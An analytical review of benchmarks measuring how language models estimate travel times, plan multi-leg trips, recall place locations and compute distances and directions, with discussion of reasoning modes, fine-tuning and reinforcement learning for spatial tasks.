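Errors can also cancel out. A model that puts the road at 14 kilometres and the traffic speed at 35 km/h also gets 24 minutes. A correct answer about a deadline therefore doesn't show that the model has the distance right, so a tester has to ask for the distance separately. The older models that Dihan and colleagues tested without a calculator had trouble even with the straight-line distance, the simplest part of the calculation.

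### Travel times from memory

Very few published tests measure how well models estimate travel times from memory. The closest evidence is three estimates that GPT-4 gave Chen and colleagues in 2024. It estimated 45 minutes to an hour for the 34 kilometres to the stadium, about an hour for the 49 kilometres to the paintball centre, and four and a half hours for the 469 kilometres to the state park. These imply average speeds of 34 to 45 km/h into a city, 49 km/h through suburbs and 104 km/h mostly on motorways.

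All of these estimates are plausible, although the paper doesn't give Waze's times for comparison. They may not have come from memory. GPT-4 cited a baseball website in the same answer as the stadium estimate, so it could probably search the web.

The times were sensible even though the directions weren't, so a believable arrival time isn't evidence that the directions are right. The stadium directions had eight major errors, including four gaps that added up to 17 kilometres. For the state park, the distances GPT-4 gave for the main roads add up to 439 kilometres, within about 7% of Waze's total, yet its route never reached the park. The times may be better than the directions because people often write how long a drive takes but seldom write out every turn.

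Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models met time constraints, such as arriving two hours before a game. They counted a constraint as met if the stated departure and arrival times fitted it, even if the directions led nowhere. GPT-4 met two of the three constraints, and Gemini and Mistral met none. Gemini picked a Friday game when the question was about the weekend, and Mistral couldn't look up the fixtures, so their failures aren't evidence that they were bad at travel times.

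One of GPT-4's two passes is also doubtful. The task was to visit the paintball centre on the next federal holiday when it was open. GPT-4 chose 4 July, a Thursday, when by its own account the centre opened only for booked groups of eight or more.

A proper test would need many pairs of places, a stated departure time for each, and recorded journey times to compare with the estimates. It should report underestimates and overestimates separately, because an estimate ten minutes too short can make a traveller miss a train, while one ten minutes too long means a short wait.

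### Several legs in one day

Trip-planning tests give a model the travel times and check whether it can build a schedule in which each leg fits the time available. They don't measure whether the model can give accurate travel times without being told them.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldTravel*, set 150 planning tasks in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. For any two activities in a row, the plan has to satisfy

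start of the next ≥ end of the previous + travel time + arrival buffer,

where the buffer covers queues, security and ticket checks. In one of their examples, a Berlin museum has tours at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00 and closes at 18:00, and the visitors want at least four hours there. Only the 14:00 tour works. Suppose lunch ends at 13:40, the journey takes 15 minutes and the ticket check takes five. The group is just in time. If the journey takes 25 minutes, they miss the tour, and the next one leaves them only two hours. A ten-minute error has cost them half the visit.

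When the booking pages came as text, GPT-5.2 produced a workable schedule for 32.7% of the tasks, the best result among ten models. With screenshots instead, it managed 19.3%. Five people with graduate-level education managed 77.9% on a sample of 30 tasks.

Wang and colleagues then took 30 of the most tightly constrained tasks and put every opening time, entry slot, travel time and buffer in the prompt. GPT-5.2 scored 36.7% with or without this information. The scores of three of the four other models changed by at most one task, and Doubao 1.8 Pro solved three fewer, so gathering the facts was not the main obstacle.

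Models had lower success rates with entry slots and opening hours than with journeys. On average, they met the requirements for entry slots and opening hours 27% of the time, compared with 40% for gaps between activities and 42% for the minimum length of visits.

The share of plans that worked also fell faster than the number of requirements alone would predict. On average across the models, 36.3% of plans worked when a task had six or seven time requirements. If each extra requirement carried the same risk of error, about 19% should still have worked with ten or eleven, but only 3.4% did. One likely reason is that the requirements interact, so moving one visit to fix a clash can create another. The tasks with more requirements may also have been harder in other ways.

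A newer model did much better on a test with a simpler time rule. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as travel agents with 800 requests for multi-day trips. The airports are real, but the flights, hotels and attractions are invented so that a program can check every detail. A plan fails the time check if the gap between two activities on the same day is shorter than the fastest door-to-door journey between them.

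GPT-5.6 failed this check on 13.3% of the tasks to which it applied. Kimi K2.5, which came second overall, failed on 50.7%, and the worst model failed on 93.8%. Only 46.2% of GPT-5.6's plans for feasible trips were fully correct, but that figure is a poor measure of how well it handles travel times, because the plans usually failed by missing a need the traveller hadn't stated, such as suitable facilities for children.

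The agents had a free tool that computed journey times by the same rule as the grader, so they didn't need to know any distances. A failure therefore means that the agent didn't use the tool or didn't plan around the result. One leg with too little time fails the whole plan, so a model can get nearly every leg right and still fail often. If a plan had ten legs and the errors were independent, a failure rate of 13.3% would mean that about 1.4% of legs were given too little time, and 50.7% would mean about 7%.

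Qi and colleagues also included 267 trips that were impossible because a named place didn't exist, no flight served a required leg, or the budget was too small. GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97% of them. None of the trips was impossible for lack of time, so TREK doesn't show whether the model would tell a traveller that they can't make their train.

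## Missing facts or faulty working

A language model that gives a traveller the wrong direction to the station may have the station's location wrong, or it may have both the traveller's and the station's locations right but miscalculate the direction between them. Checking a map would correct the first error, and using a calculator would correct the second.

Researchers disagree about which cause matters more. *From Symbolic to Geometric* (2026) attributes the errors to faulty working. It argues that language models treat place names, coordinates and words like "north" as symbols, without an explicit representation of space, and can't reliably do the long arithmetic that coordinates require. Böckling and colleagues similarly concluded from MultiGlobeQA that computation is the bottleneck. By contrast, Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, found that their models had more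 trouble producing the locations of places than reasoning about locations they were given.

Chu and colleagues got better results in new areas with a continuous code, but coordinates written as digits worked best for recalling the description of a spot the model had already seen, because an exact pair of numbers identifies the spot like a label.

### Asking again with the facts

Comparing a model's closed-book score with its score on supplied facts gives a rough measure of each cause. Suppose a model knows the facts for a share k of the questions, and gets the working right for a share w of the questions whose facts it has. If it never guesses correctly, it scores

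k × w

from memory and w with the facts supplied. A model that scores 30% from memory and 90% with the facts therefore knew the facts for about a third of the questions and rarely made mistakes in the working. If it scores 30% and then 40%, it knew the facts for three-quarters of the questions and usually got the working wrong.

The comparison works only if both tests ask the same questions and the supplied facts don't reveal the answer. Masis and O'Connor's main comparison meets neither condition. They used 1,000 Wikipedia descriptions that locate places by their neighbours, in the style of "about midway between Winsford and Crewe". In the knowledge test, the model was given only the place's name and country and had to produce its bounding box, the rectangle of latitude and longitude that encloses it. In the reasoning test, it was given the description and the neighbours' coordinates, but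 not the place's name. Three open models from 2024 missed by 222 to 333 kilometres on average in the first test and by 36 to 92 in the second.

But Winsford and Crewe are only about 11 kilometres apart, so a model that repeated the coordinates of either town would be about six kilometres off. The small errors in the reasoning test may be due more to the supplied coordinates than to reasoning.

Masis and O'Connor also ran a fairer comparison, giving three models the same descriptions with and without the neighbours' coordinates. Adding the coordinates cut the average error from 115 to 36 kilometres for Qwen2.5 72B and from 120 to 83 for Llama 3.3 70B, so these two had lacked facts. The error rose from 69 to 92 kilometres for Llama 3.1 405B. All three models were bad at the working even with the coordinates, and their boxes scored only about 0.25 or less out of 1 for overlap with the true ones.

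### What five models knew about 18 cities

*UrbanGeoEval* (Bao, Qi and colleagues), presented at the language-processing conference ACL in July 2026, has separate tests for knowledge and reasoning. The knowledge test has about 54,000 multiple-choice questions, about 3,000 for each of 18 cities on six continents. A program generated them from OpenStreetMap data using 20 templates.

This test covered only five models, all from 2024. GPT-4o scored highest, at 54.59%, followed by Qwen2.5 72B at 47.64% and Llama 3.1 70B at 45.71%. Most questions seem to have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

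| Subject | GPT-4o (% right) | Average of five models (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses, coordinates and distances of single places | 38.8 | 29.3 |
| Names, addresses and contents of areas | 68.2 | 55.2 |
| Lengths and junctions of roads | 59.6 | 38.2 |
| Types of place | 76.2 | 74.7 |
| Comparing areas by size or number of places | 53.3 | 47.3 |
| Surroundings, such as the nearest place to another | 28.9 | 24.9 |

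The models did best when a place's name suggested the answer, as "Hospital" suggests the type of place. They did little better than guessing on questions about a place's surroundings, the subject closest to "what is near my hotel?"

The wrong options revealed some of the answers. In the coordinate questions, they lie about a kilometre from the right answer on every side, so the right answer is always the one in the middle. GPT-4o got 56% of these questions right in San Francisco, which could reflect either knowledge or use of this pattern. The other four models got 13% to 16%, which is worse than guessing, so they clearly weren't using it.

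One pair of templates comes close to repeating a question with the facts supplied. Both ask for the distance between two places, but one adds some information about the surroundings as a hint. In San Francisco, the hint raised GPT-4o's score from 20% to 68%, Llama 3.1 70B's from 33% to 55% and Qwen2.5 72B's from 36% to 48%. Llama 3.1 8B gained only one percentage point, and Qwen2.5 7B fell from 40% to 27%. Apparently only the larger models could use the extra facts.

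GPT-4o's score varied by 28 points between cities, from 64.7% in San Francisco to 36.9% in New Delhi. The other models' scores varied by only 9 to 11 points, though Bao and colleagues describe these gaps as comparable to GPT-4o's. They attribute the gaps to training text that covers some regions better than others. However, Qwen2.5 72B did slightly better in New Delhi than its own average, and Llama 3.1 8B scored higher in Cairo (39%) than in New York (33%). All five models scored below average in Rio de Janeiro, Buenos Aires, Dubai and Moscow, which is better evidence of uneven coverage than GPT-4o's low score in New Delhi.

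### Working from supplied coordinates

The reasoning test has 3,148 questions, based on scenarios that 15 annotators collected from travel forums, guides and mapping services. Its seven tasks are distance, direction, the relation between two roads or areas, the best order for visiting several places, the likely destination of a trip, driving directions and recommendations. The prompt supplies raw coordinates, and the 18 models could not use tools.

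Each response gets two marks. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, marks the written reasoning out of 15 or 20, depending on the task. A program marks the final answer out of 10 in five of the tasks, and GPT-4o does so for driving directions and recommendations. The program takes off one mark for every kilometre of error in a distance. For a direction, the mark is

10 − 0.25 × error in degrees,

with two more marks off if the compass point is wrong, and never less than zero. An answer 40 degrees off therefore gets nothing.

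Qwen3.5-397B came first with 85.6% and o3-mini second with 85.3%. At least 60% of the available marks are for the reasoning, however, so these totals don't mean that 85% of the answers were right. The marks for final answers alone, averaged over the seven tasks, are lower:

| Model | Total (%) | Final answers only (%) | Distance answers (out of 10) | Direction answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
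| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.6 | 82 | 9.99 | 9.74 |
| o3-mini | 85.3 | 79 | 9.94 | 8.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.2 | 68 | 9.76 | 6.53 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 61 | 8.55 | 1.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2 | 37 | 7.13 | 0.56 |

On questions about directions, GPT-4o got 78% of the marks for reasoning but only 18% of the marks for answers. It usually described a sound method and then produced the wrong number. Qwen3.5-397B, a model from early 2026, made almost no such mistakes, and its average error on distances was about ten metres. GPT-5.1 also had little trouble with the calculation track of GPSBench, which Truong and colleagues kept separate from the questions about places.

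GPT-4o scored 54.6% for knowledge and 74.3% for reasoning, but we can't conclude that it was weaker at knowledge than at reasoning. The two tests use different questions, and only the reasoning score includes marks for method.

Across the 18 models, the correlation between direction and planning scores was 0.93, and Bao and colleagues conclude that failures on complex tasks often come from weak basic skills. That is plausible, but the models range from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and stronger models would tend to do better on both tasks even if neither depended on the other.

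### Three ways to go wrong

The first kind of failure that Bao and colleagues describe is arithmetic drift, in which a model follows the right method but makes numerical mistakes. In their example, a model had to find the distance from the White House to the Pentagon, which is 3.34 kilometres. It used the haversine formula, the standard one for distances on a sphere:

1. It converted the coordinates to radians and rounded them to four decimal places. Both differences, in latitude and in longitude, came out as 0.0005. The true values are about 0.00045 and 0.00034.
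2. It combined them into an intermediate value of 0.0000001111.
3. It needed the square root, which is 0.000333, but used 0.001054. That is the root of a number ten times as large, so it had probably misplaced the decimal point.
4. It doubled the result, multiplied by the Earth's radius and answered 13.43 kilometres.

Even with the correct root, the rounding would have given an answer of about 4.2 kilometres. The judge gave 12 of the 15 marks for reasoning, so an answer four times too large earned 48% of the total marks.

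The second kind is a failure to reconstruct shapes from coordinates, which the paper calls topological blindness. One question lists five points on Columbus Avenue in New York and five on Broadway, and the model has to say whether the roads cross. The model looked for a point in both lists, found none, wrote out formulas for the slopes without calculating them, and answered that the roads don't meet. In fact they cross between latitude 40.7725, where Columbus Avenue is about 15 metres west of Broadway, and 40.7747, where it is about 120 metres east. The judge marked the answer wrong but placed the crossing at 40.7747, where the roads are a block apart.

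Another question of this kind seems to have the wrong answer in its key. It asks whether the road called Central Park West passes through Central Park, touches it or lies outside it. The answer in the key is "touch", which is true of the real park. But the six boundary points in the prompt cover less than a quarter of the park's length, and they place the road a few metres inside the boundary for about 400 metres. A model that did the geometry perfectly would answer "passes through" and get no marks. The tested model gave that answer, although it also misplaced one of the points. To match the key, a model would have to remember the real park, which the reasoning test is supposed to make unnecessary.

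The third kind is invented road connections, where a model's route goes straight from one road to another that it doesn't meet. The published navigation example lists five road segments in Seattle and asks for the shortest drive from the art museum to Madison Park. A turn from the I-5 Express directly on to East Madison Street would be an invented connection, because those segments share no end point. The model made a milder mistake. It didn't add up the lengths, and chose four connected segments totalling about 9.2 kilometres when three would have taken 8.3.

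The model also answered a question about museums in Washington incorrectly, although the prompt contained all the information needed. The user wanted the most popular educational museum within 600 metres. The model recommended the National Children's Museum and gave its distance as 375 metres, but the supplied coordinates put it about 1.5 kilometres away. The judge called the model's distances reasonable, gave full marks for that step, and gave the answer five out of ten overall.

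Bao and colleagues checked the judge against three human experts on 90 responses, and its marks had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs. A second judge model ranked the tested models in nearly the same order. The rankings are therefore probably sound, but the totals may be too high where the judge missed an error.

### The same questions with and without facts

MultiGlobeQA gives a cleaner comparison because every model got the same questions in each condition. Böckling and colleagues wrote 65 templates covering 14 kinds of spatial question and computed the answers from three knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. The main results come from a subset of 4,979 English questions. The nine models were small or medium-sized, and most came from late 2025 or 2026. These are the percentages of right answers for five of them:

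| Model | From memory | Facts supplied | Facts supplied, with Python | Model finds facts in the database, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5 | 49.1 | 65.3 | 49.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.7 | 50.3 | 63.3 | 47.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 12.4 | 51.0 | 61.4 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7 | 57.0 | 60.2 | 29.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 15.1 | 34.1 | 13.5 | 31.5 |

Answering from memory, all nine models scored below the 28.8% that a program would get by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. This is a demanding comparison, because the program would need the answer key to know which answers are most common. Answering "no" to every yes-or-no question would get 61% of them right, and only Qwen3.5-27B did better. On all other questions, the open models got at most 5.9% right from memory, and Gemini 3 Flash got 11.6%.

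With the facts and Python, Qwen3.8-27B reached 65.3%. When the researchers also turned on built-in reasoning and allowed longer output, two models got to nearly 68%, the highest any model reached. The format of the facts hardly mattered, with averages of 45.4% for plain sentences, 44.3% for raw database entries and 43.6% for structured data. The language of the question also made little difference. For the five models tested from memory in all 17 languages, scores in the best and worst languages differed by at most 5.7 points.

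### Refusals and false premises

The scores from memory depend heavily on how often a model answered. The prompt let models return an empty answer if they didn't have one, and the scoring counted empty answers as wrong. gpt-oss-120B answered only 24% of the questions and got about half of those right, for a score of 12.4%. Gemma 3 27B answered 97% and got 17% of those right, for a score of 16.7%. Gemma ranks higher, but a traveller would be better off with gpt-oss because its answers were right far more often.

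Many of the places are also obscure. One question is whether BCA is east of Duquinha, and another is how far Mbélé is from Bilsem. Few people could answer either from memory, and declining to answer is the sensible response.

In the full benchmark, 3,589 questions rest on a false premise, for example by asking about a type of place that doesn't exist in the region. A model should reject these and answer the rest, but without access to facts, models usually refused answerable questions more often than they rejected false premises. With the database, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and the two gpt-oss models rejected 62% to 84% of the false premises and refused 11% to 27% of comparable answerable questions.

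The Qwen models and GLM-4.7-Flash reached their step or output limits in 75% to 98% of cases when a question had a false premise. The same could happen when a traveller asks for a pharmacy near a hotel that has none nearby, because the model never finds a result that would end its search.

### Richer and poorer regions

Böckling and colleagues found that the gap in models' performance between high-income and low-income countries grew when the models were given the relevant facts and Python, which suggests that missing facts aren't the only cause. From memory, eight of the nine models did better on high-income countries, by up to 5.8 points. With the facts and Python, all nine did, by 2.3 to 9.0 points.

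Those gaps are in percentage points, and the scores were much higher with the facts supplied. Gemini 3 Flash's gap of 5.8 points from memory was about a quarter of its score of 22.7%, while the largest gap with the facts, 9.0 points for Qwen3.5-35B, was about a sixth of its score of 55.0%. The supplied facts were also uneven, since the typical text for a high-income country was 1.4 times as long. The result suggests that missing knowledge isn't the only cause of the gap, but it can't show whether the models reason worse about poor regions or had less information to reason with.

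The gap between high-income and low-income countries is less certain when the models answer from memory. On the full set of questions, six models did better on high-income countries, while the three Qwen models did better on low-income countries.

### Is computation the bottleneck?

Böckling and colleagues base their conclusion on the questions that models still failed when given the facts and Python. But supplying the facts improved scores more than adding Python did. Without GLM-4.7-Flash, which mostly ran out of steps, the average score was about 18% from memory, 47% with the facts, and 59% with the facts and Python.

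Some of the remaining failures had causes other than mistakes in computation. With the facts and Python, the nine models answered an average of 53.7% of the questions correctly and 16.2% wrongly. They refused 7.9%, ran out of steps or output on 15.4%, and hit technical errors on 6.8%, mostly because the text was too long for the model. When GLM-4.7-Flash was given built-in reasoning and a higher output limit, its score rose from 13.5% to 53.1%, so the test's limits had caused many of that model's failures.

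The results also vary enormously with the kind of question. These are averages for the nine models with the facts and Python:

| Kind of question | Published example | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | What are the latitude and longitude of the centre of Ruse? | 86 |
| Direction | Is BCA east of Duquinha? | 85 |
| Shape | Is Afder more compact than Fafan? | 26 |
| What lies within a distance | How many people live within 5 km of Choco? | 24 |
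| Grid cells | Which grid cell contains both DHL and Auto Will? | 11 |

Models averaged only 33.0% on direction questions from memory and 85% when given both facts and Python, so the two figures alone can't separate the effects of each. The 33.0% is also hard to interpret because it counts refusals as wrong and most of the questions had only two or three possible answers. In the UrbanGeoEval results, the best models worked out directions almost perfectly from coordinates without any code. For models that strong, missing facts are the likelier cause of wrong directions.

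Some specialist questions involve grid systems such as Uber's H3, which divide the Earth's surface into cells and give each one a code that the model must produce exactly. On 61% of these questions, models called an H3 function that doesn't exist, most often one from an earlier version of the library. These errors reflect a missing fact about the software rather than faulty geometry. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* warns of a related weakness, which is that models become unreliable again whenever they have to choose the operations themselves.

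The outdated function can't explain every failure, because a model could read the error message and try again. Some questions may also be incomplete. H3 has cells of many sizes, and the published example about DHL doesn't specify a size, so several codes could be correct. Models never correctly answered a question that asked for a cell in two systems at once, and the published example of that kind doesn't specify a size either. But questions about grid cells make up only 7% of the subset, and without them the overall average would rise only from 53.7% to about 57%.

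The 24% score on questions about what lies within a given distance is also a poor measure of how well models can find a café. More than half of those questions ask for the population within a radius, and models almost never answered these correctly. If they got none of the population questions right, they must have answered at least 48% of the others correctly.

Böckling and colleagues gave a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, the facts for 109 questions and let it write code with any library and no limit on steps. It got 73.4% right. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52.9% on the same questions under the usual limits, and 64.2% with built-in reasoning and longer output.

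The researchers chose as close to equal numbers of easy and hard questions as they could, so the sample is harder than the full benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered all 53 questions that at least four of the nine other models had solved, 20 of the 28 that one to three had solved, and 7 of the 28 that none had solved. Its 21 failures in the last group are the best evidence that computation still limits a leading model, but that is a small number, and some of the questions may be faulty or incomplete, like the grid question that gives no size.

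### Everyday questions and specialist ones

Calculating the direction between two landmarks, or the distance from a hotel to a given pharmacy, takes only a few steps, and strong models of 2026 can do it. The hard part is knowing where the places are or, for a question like "is there a pharmacy nearby?", having a complete list of pharmacies.

In MultiGlobeQA, most models did much better when they looked facts up in the database than when they searched the web. Qwen3.5-27B scored 44.3% with the database, 22.6% with web search and 22.7% from memory. But for most models, at least one database search returned nothing on 17% to 44% of the questions. A model may therefore fail because it can't find the facts, even if it can do the working.

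A model's working matters more when a question involves shapes. When given the facts and Python, models scored about 20 points lower on questions about areas with boundaries than on questions about single points. A question about whether a route passes a park involves a line and the edge of an area, so it is more like the question about Columbus Avenue and Broadway than one about compass directions. Scores also fell from 69% on questions that needed 9 to 16 facts to 36% on those that needed 17 or more, partly because the text became too long for some models.

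Planning a day out is the clearest everyday case of faulty working. On the hardest trips in *WorldTravel*, giving GPT-5.2 every opening time and travel time did not improve its success rate. So single questions about landmarks depend mainly on facts, at least for strong models, while a plan with many parts can fail even when the model has every fact it needs.

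## Whether longer reasoning and further training help

Longer reasoning might help a model that makes mistakes in its reasoning, and further training might teach a model facts it lacks. Many recent models have a thinking mode that users can switch on to make the model write out its reasoning at length before answering. Two benchmarks from August 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether this mode helps with geography.

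### Thinking on and off

Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBenchLLM*, combined 12 public datasets into 17 sets with 421,041 questions, 191,807 of them for testing. They sorted the sets into three levels. Knowledge covers facts such as a place's coordinates, reasoning covers school exams and puzzles about where objects are, and application covers recommending places and finding paths. They ran three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with thinking on and off, and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss with only a small allowance for thinking. These are the percentages correct on ten of the sets:

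| Task | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of a place | 39 | 43 | 72 |
| Yes-or-no facts | 64 | 67 | 73 |
| Chinese school exams, first set | 55 | 63 | 57 |
| Chinese school exams, second set | 77 | 82 | 79 |
| Object at the end of a described path | 4 | 29 | 37 |
| Relations between described objects | 46 | 64 | 86 |
| Direction worked out through other points | 23 | 53 | 64 |
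| Shortest path on a grid | 51 | 81 | 80 |
| Shortest path to one goal | 53 | 92 | 90 |
| Shortest path through several goals | 4 | 62 | 57 |

With thinking turned on, the 8-billion-parameter model beat gpt-oss, a model 15 times its size, on five of the ten reasoning and application sets. Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that thinking matters more than size for tasks centred on reasoning, and that size matters more for facts. The comparison slightly favours the smaller model, because gpt-oss was given less room for reasoning.

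A fairer comparison is Qwen3-8B with and without thinking. Thinking raised its score by an average of 33 points in the last six rows, where the prompt contains everything the model needs. It gained five to eight points on the exams, which also require remembered geography, and three or four on the two sets of facts. The gains on facts amount to about three more right answers out of 87 on coordinates and five more out of 181 on yes-or-no questions. Size made a much bigger difference to coordinates. Without thinking, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 got 14% right, while Qwen3-8B got 39%.

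The six sets with large gains involve invented objects and grids, so they don't show that thinking helps a model navigate real streets. Results on some of the other sets are hard to interpret. On location questions that people had typed into Bing, the smallest Qwen3 scored highest, but the score counts words shared with the expected answer, so it probably reflects the style of an answer more than the knowledge in it.

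Longer reasoning mainly helps a model make fewer mistakes in its reasoning steps. If it raises the share of questions with correct steps from 50% to 90%, the accuracy of a model that knows all the facts rises from 50% to 90%, but that of a model that knows the facts for only a tenth of the questions rises from 5% to 9%.

### When thinking lowers the score

This accounts for much of the apparent conflict with MultiGlobeQA, whose questions are mostly about obscure places. Böckling and colleagues found that reasoning before answering lowered the scores of seven of their nine models when no facts were supplied. On questions other than yes-or-no ones, the models averaged 4.8% without reasoning and 4.4% with it. They knew so few of the facts that better reasoning could hardly help.

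That doesn't explain why scores fell, though. For gpt-oss-20B, which dropped from 16.5% to 4.5%, the main reason was length. It reached the output limit of 32,768 tokens before finishing 86.9% of its answers. Other models changed how often they were willing to answer:

| Model | Answered, without and with reasoning (%) | Right when it answered (%) | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 37 → 7 | 45 → 64 | 16.5 → 4.5 |
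| Qwen3.5-35B | 30 → 15 | 57 → 67 | 17.3 → 10.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42 → 54 | 44 → 25 | 18.5 → 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 24 → 59 | 52 → 30 | 12.4 → 17.6 |

Qwen3.5-35B's score fell because it declined more questions, but the answers it did give were slightly more reliable. gpt-oss-120B was one of the two models whose scores rose. Its score rose because it attempted many more questions, although it got most of them wrong.

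Böckling and colleagues retested three models with the facts and Python supplied. Thinking raised all three scores, mainly because more runs finished. It did not make the two stronger models more accurate on the questions they answered. Python already did the arithmetic, so there were fewer steps that thinking could improve.

Thinking should help most when a model has the facts but doesn't use them in a quick answer. Fulman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could give the coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still get the direction between them wrong. Neither benchmark isolates such cases. A tester could isolate them by asking for the coordinates of both places, keeping only the pairs that the model places correctly, and then asking for the direction with thinking on and off.

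### Teaching directions to a small model

Further training can be very effective on a narrow task. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, from November 2026, used Cohn and Blackwell's questions about lakes, parks, roads and islands. Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 4.4% before training, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, mostly because it repeated a direction from the question. After training on about 78% of the questions, it scored 100%.

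The researchers then left out parts of the training data to see what the model had learned:

| Left out of training | Score on the questions left out (%) |
|---|---|
| The verbs "unicycling" and "perambulating" | 100 |
| Questions beginning "She is" | 100 |
| The road template | 100 |
| Every question with one particular answer, such as north | 94 |
| Every template except the basic lake question | 59 |
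| Questions that mention north-east or south-west | 33 |

Changing the verbs and subjects made no difference, but the model trained only on the lake question got every island question wrong. It had learned to name the direction opposite the shore, which is right for a lake but backwards for the sea around an island.

A stricter test used training questions with none of the benchmark's verbs or subjects, such as one about Linda sauntering along the edge of an oasis. The model scored 81% on the original questions after training on lake-like and island-like versions of these, with the benchmark's instructions included. The researchers then studied its failures, added paraphrases of the phrases that caused them, and repeated this until the model reached 100%. Three other models with up to two billion parameters also reached 100% with the final training set. Because the researchers used the test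 to decide what to teach, the 81% is better evidence than the 100% of how well the gains carry over to new wordings.

The models learned a flexible version of the test's format. On StepGame, a set of puzzles about chains of directions, the Gemma models from the leave-out experiments scored between 12.7% and 14.9%, compared with 14.2% before training and 11.1% for guessing. Training on StepGame didn't help much with the lakes and islands either, where the best score was 14.4%.

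The training also weakened some of the model's other abilities. Its score fell from 69% to between 50% and 61% on an easy school science test, and from 35% to between 27% and 31% on a harder one, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. The researchers call these losses minor, but they measured them on the leave-out models, not the final one. They also trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

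### Giving a model the geometry directly

*From Symbolic to Geometric* (June 2026) changed the model's input. A separate program turns the position and shape of each place into a list of numbers (256 for places in a city), and a small adapter passes this list to Qwen3-8B as if it were a word. The researchers trained the model on 30,000 questions about areas, lengths, distances, overlaps and nearest neighbours, with the intermediate steps written out. They also trained an ordinary Qwen3-8B on the same questions with coordinates as text.

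These are the results for points and roads in Los Angeles. The distances are apparently in metres:

| Method | Average error in distance | Nearest road chosen correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B trained on written coordinates | 8,862 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, written coordinates | 1,688 | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B with location vectors | 883 | 84 |
| Small network using the same vectors, with no language model | 544 | 95 |

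The test places were not in the training data, and a model trained on Los Angeles worked nearly as well on Beijing, except on areas, where performance fell by 46%. This is good evidence that the model learned a general skill of reading spatial relations from the vectors.

This isn't knowledge of places, however, because the researchers replaced every name with an index number. Another program has to find the hotel and the station and supply their vectors, and that program could then compute the distance exactly. With an average error of 883 metres, the model would be useless for checking whether a hospital is within 200 metres.

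The model's main advantage is speed. It took 1.9 seconds per distance question, compared with 140 seconds for Qwen3-8B reasoning over written coordinates and 22 seconds for a version that called a distance tool. Long reasoning also often failed to produce an answer. DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, gave a valid answer to 3% of the point-to-road distance questions in Beijing and 1% in Los Angeles, often because it lost track of the question during its intermediate calculations. The other large models had little chance to write out their reasoning because the prompt told them to output only a number.

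### Training on one city

In *CityGPT*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model about a city through simulated walks. A program followed routes on a map of Beijing and recorded the roads and places along the way. This produced 30,000 walks and 48,551 questions and answers about individual places. The researchers added 7,992 worked examples of distance and direction problems from San Francisco, along with about 45,000 general examples to limit forgetting.

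The test is multiple choice, with four to ten options. These are the percentages correct in London for two models trained on the Beijing data:

| Model | Places and roads | Reasoning, route supplied | Reasoning from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 51 | 75 | 32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 | 36 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 57 | 83 | 60 |

The gains with a supplied route suggest that both models learned to add up its legs, a skill that works in any city. The gains on questions answered from memory are harder to explain, because the Beijing walks and the San Francisco examples contain nothing about London's streets. Perhaps the training helped Llama 3 use what it already knew about London, or taught it to spot patterns in the answer options. Repeating the test with invented names would show which explanation is right.

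Learning the facts of a particular city seems to have contributed little. Qwen2.5-7B got 52.5% of the London questions about places and roads right after training on London data, compared with 51.1% after training on Beijing data. The version trained on the local city beat all three others in London and in Beijing, and its lead in Beijing was 2 to 6.5 points. But in New York the Paris version did as well as the local one, and in Paris the Beijing version did better than the local one. Training Llama 3 on map data turned straight into conversations, without the walks and worked examples, lowered its score on Beijing's places from 29% to 22%.

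Like the direction training, this training weakened the model's other abilities. Llama 3's score on school mathematics fell from 79% to 61%. Feng and colleagues then gave less weight to examples that were hard for the model to learn, which restored part of its general knowledge but not its mathematical ability.

Later projects have added more geometry and road data to training. *GeoResponder* (2025) trains models first on coordinates, then on distance and direction, and finally on searches such as finding the nearest road. Across four cities, its best versions cut distance errors by 80% to 95% and raised the share of nearest roads found by 146% to 657%. The largest percentages may overstate the improvement because ordinary models started near zero. For example, a 657% rise from 2% would give only 15%.

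*SPAR* (2026) trains a model on a whole city's places, road sequences, route distances and travel times so that it can recommend destinations. The training is meant to teach the model facts about that city, so the developer would have to update the model when a road closes or a café moves.

When a model is trained on facts about a real city, it is hard to tell what it learned from that training, because it may have read about the city before. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) avoids this problem by using 1,024 invented places. The researchers train a model on the distances and directions between some pairs of places, then ask it about other pairs. To answer, the model has to work out where the places are, because memorising the training statements isn't enough.

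### Rewards for being close

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Geography suits this method because a program can measure how far off an answer is.

*Reasoning Over Space* (2026) does this for predicting the next place a person will visit. Between a maximum for close predictions and a minimum for distant ones, the reward falls linearly with log(1 + d), where d is the distance in kilometres from the true place. Moving a prediction from two kilometres away to one changes the logarithm by 0.41, but moving it from 101 to 100 changes it by only 0.01, so the model has most to gain from getting the neighbourhood right.

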